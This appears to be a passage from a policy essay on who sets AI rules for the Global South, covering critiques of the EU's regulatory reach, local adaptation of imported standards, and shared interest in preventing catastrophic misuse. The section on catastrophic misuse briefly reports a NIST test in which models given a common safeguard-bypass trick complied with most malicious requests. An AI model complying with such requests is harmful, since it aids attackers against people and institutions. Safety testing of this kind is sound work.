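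Mei and Broyde's main argument is that a rule is legitimate only if the people it governs can consent to it, contest it or refuse it through their own institutions. The EU's AI rules would meet this condition in Zambia if its parliament debated and passed them, but not if a supplier applied them there for its own convenience, although they might help Zambians just as much either way. Mei and Broyde also criticise the American approach, because public bodies there often use AI without legislation and people can claim their rights only after they have been harmed.

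*How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (Bhatti, 2026) makes the most forceful attack on the EU, calling the export of its digital rules "regulatory imperialism". Bhatti's employer, the Center for Data Innovation, is part of ITIF, which has received funding from technology companies that EU rules constrain, including Google and Microsoft. That funding is a reason to check her evidence carefully, though it does not make her wrong.

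Bhatti argues that EU lawmakers know their rules affect people abroad, who have no vote on them. Her best example is data protection. One study found that the EU's adequacy status, which lets personal data flow freely from the EU, raised countries' digital trade by up to 14 percent. Kenya passed a law based on the GDPR with EU support but did not get the status. Only two of the 16 adequacy decisions in force, those for Argentina and Uruguay, cover countries in the Global South.

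Copying the law also cost money. Kenya's data protection office reported that it lacked 76 percent of the resources it needed for its 2022–2025 plan. In 2022 Cape Verde's regulator authorised more than 1,300 data transfers abroad and fined nobody. Brazil's privacy law created a market for compliance technology, but by 2021 that market had 17 Western suppliers and four Brazilian ones.

Some of the evidence in Bhatti's paper is weaker than it looks. The European Commission had proposed adequacy status for Brazil four months before the paper came out. Bhatti also cites a study that attributes a 9.1 percent fall in South Africa's output between 2013 and 2018 to data restrictions, but the GDPR applied only from May 2018, so it cannot explain most of the fall. Kenya's shortage of money is a good argument for simpler rules, wherever they come from, because a regulator without staff could not enforce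 rules written in Kenya either.

Her charge of coercion applies at least as well to the United States, which obtained Malaysia's promises on product tests by threatening a tariff. The flexible, innovation-friendly rules she recommends are also closer to American than European practice, so a country that followed her advice would still be under foreign influence.

### Who writes the rules, and who rewrites them

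Okolo and Raji share Bhatti's view that foreign rules often fit badly, but they want broader participation in governance rather than lighter regulation. They write about the "Global Majority", meaning marginalised countries in Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and Oceania. These countries depend on systems built from Western data and on principles most of them did not help to write. Vashistha (2026), in *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race*, also complains that most of the world has little say in how AI is built, tested and governed.

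The African Union's strategy shows that a different group of writers may notice different risks. According to Okolo and Raji, it draws on Ubuntu, an African idea that people are human through their relations with others. The risks it lists include unemployment, unequal access to AI and the loss of indigenous knowledge. A ministry could comply fully with the AI Act while its chatbot replaced the village clerks who used to explain benefits in person, and auditors would not have to report the change.

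Locally written rules can have gaps too. Okolo and Raji criticise a Nigerian bill for having few technical details and no provisions on inclusive growth or sustainability, both of which the OECD's principles cover. By their standard, borrowing from the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, would have improved the bill. A government with a seat in standard-setting also may not represent its people, and one that jails its critics could use the seat to argue against protecting them.

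Other observers would judge a rule more by whether it works than by where it came from, because governments choose what to import and then rewrite it. South Korea set its own threshold for powerful models, Brazil altered Japan's television standard and then exported the result, and Uganda's developers retrained a Chinese model in Ugandan languages. On this view, describing such countries as victims of imperialism underrates their officials, who can read a foreign law as critically as anyone.

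The argument that importing countries can adapt standards to their own values is most convincing for laws, because a parliament can amend them line by line. It is less convincing for an ISO standard that a country adopts word for word, and weaker still for an AI model, because nobody can simply find and delete a learned behavior. The countries with the least expertise are also the least able to rewrite what they import. An official can easily take credit scoring off a list of high-risk uses, but may never notice that an accuracy test averages results over 14 languages, which can hide poor performance in one of them.

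### Catastrophic misuse and loss of control

Rules against helping someone make a biological weapon should be easier to share than rules about political speech, and governments have at least said they are worried about such severe harms. In November 2023, 28 countries and the EU signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The signatories included Chile, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda and Singapore, as well as China and the United States. The declaration also mentions loss of control, and China's own safety framework covers both biological weapons and loss of control.

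Smaller states also have a practical interest in AI safety testing, because an attacker can use a model against a hospital in Accra as easily as one in Boston. When NIST tested DeepSeek's 2025 models with a common trick for getting around safeguards, the most secure of them complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a joint test by the British and American governments in July 2026, before the developer was due to release the model's weights. Ghana could use the findings to protect its hospitals without paying for the test.

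Catastrophic misuse and loss of control are not the top priorities in smaller states' own documents. Neither is among the African Union's four groups of risks. The Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence, which governments adopted in Kigali in April 2025, concentrated on computing power, skills and a proposed $60 billion fund. Schwab and colleagues found only one ban on AI help with weapons of mass destruction in twenty jurisdictions. A ministry with three AI specialists could reasonably assign them to its benefits chatbot and leave pathogen risks to the British and American governments.

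The priority can also serve the interests of those who promote it. If governments forbade developers to publish the weights of capable models, fewer criminals could misuse them, but Uganda's developers would lose the free models they build on. American and Chinese companies would gain customers, because more countries would have to rent AI from them.

Unlike China's content rules, preventing mass death is a shared interest because it does not depend on any one country's politics. Countries can still dispute how to share the costs and who decides which models are too dangerous to release. Concern about losing control of AI is somewhat less widely shared, because experts disagree about how likely it is.

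The Singapore Consensus compares AI safety to aviation, where rival manufacturers share safety information. The comparison suits smaller states fairly well because, although few of them build aircraft, their regulators can read accident reports and ground planes. For AI, a smaller state could support tests for dangerous capabilities and, in return, ask to see the results and have a say before anyone restricts the models its developers use.
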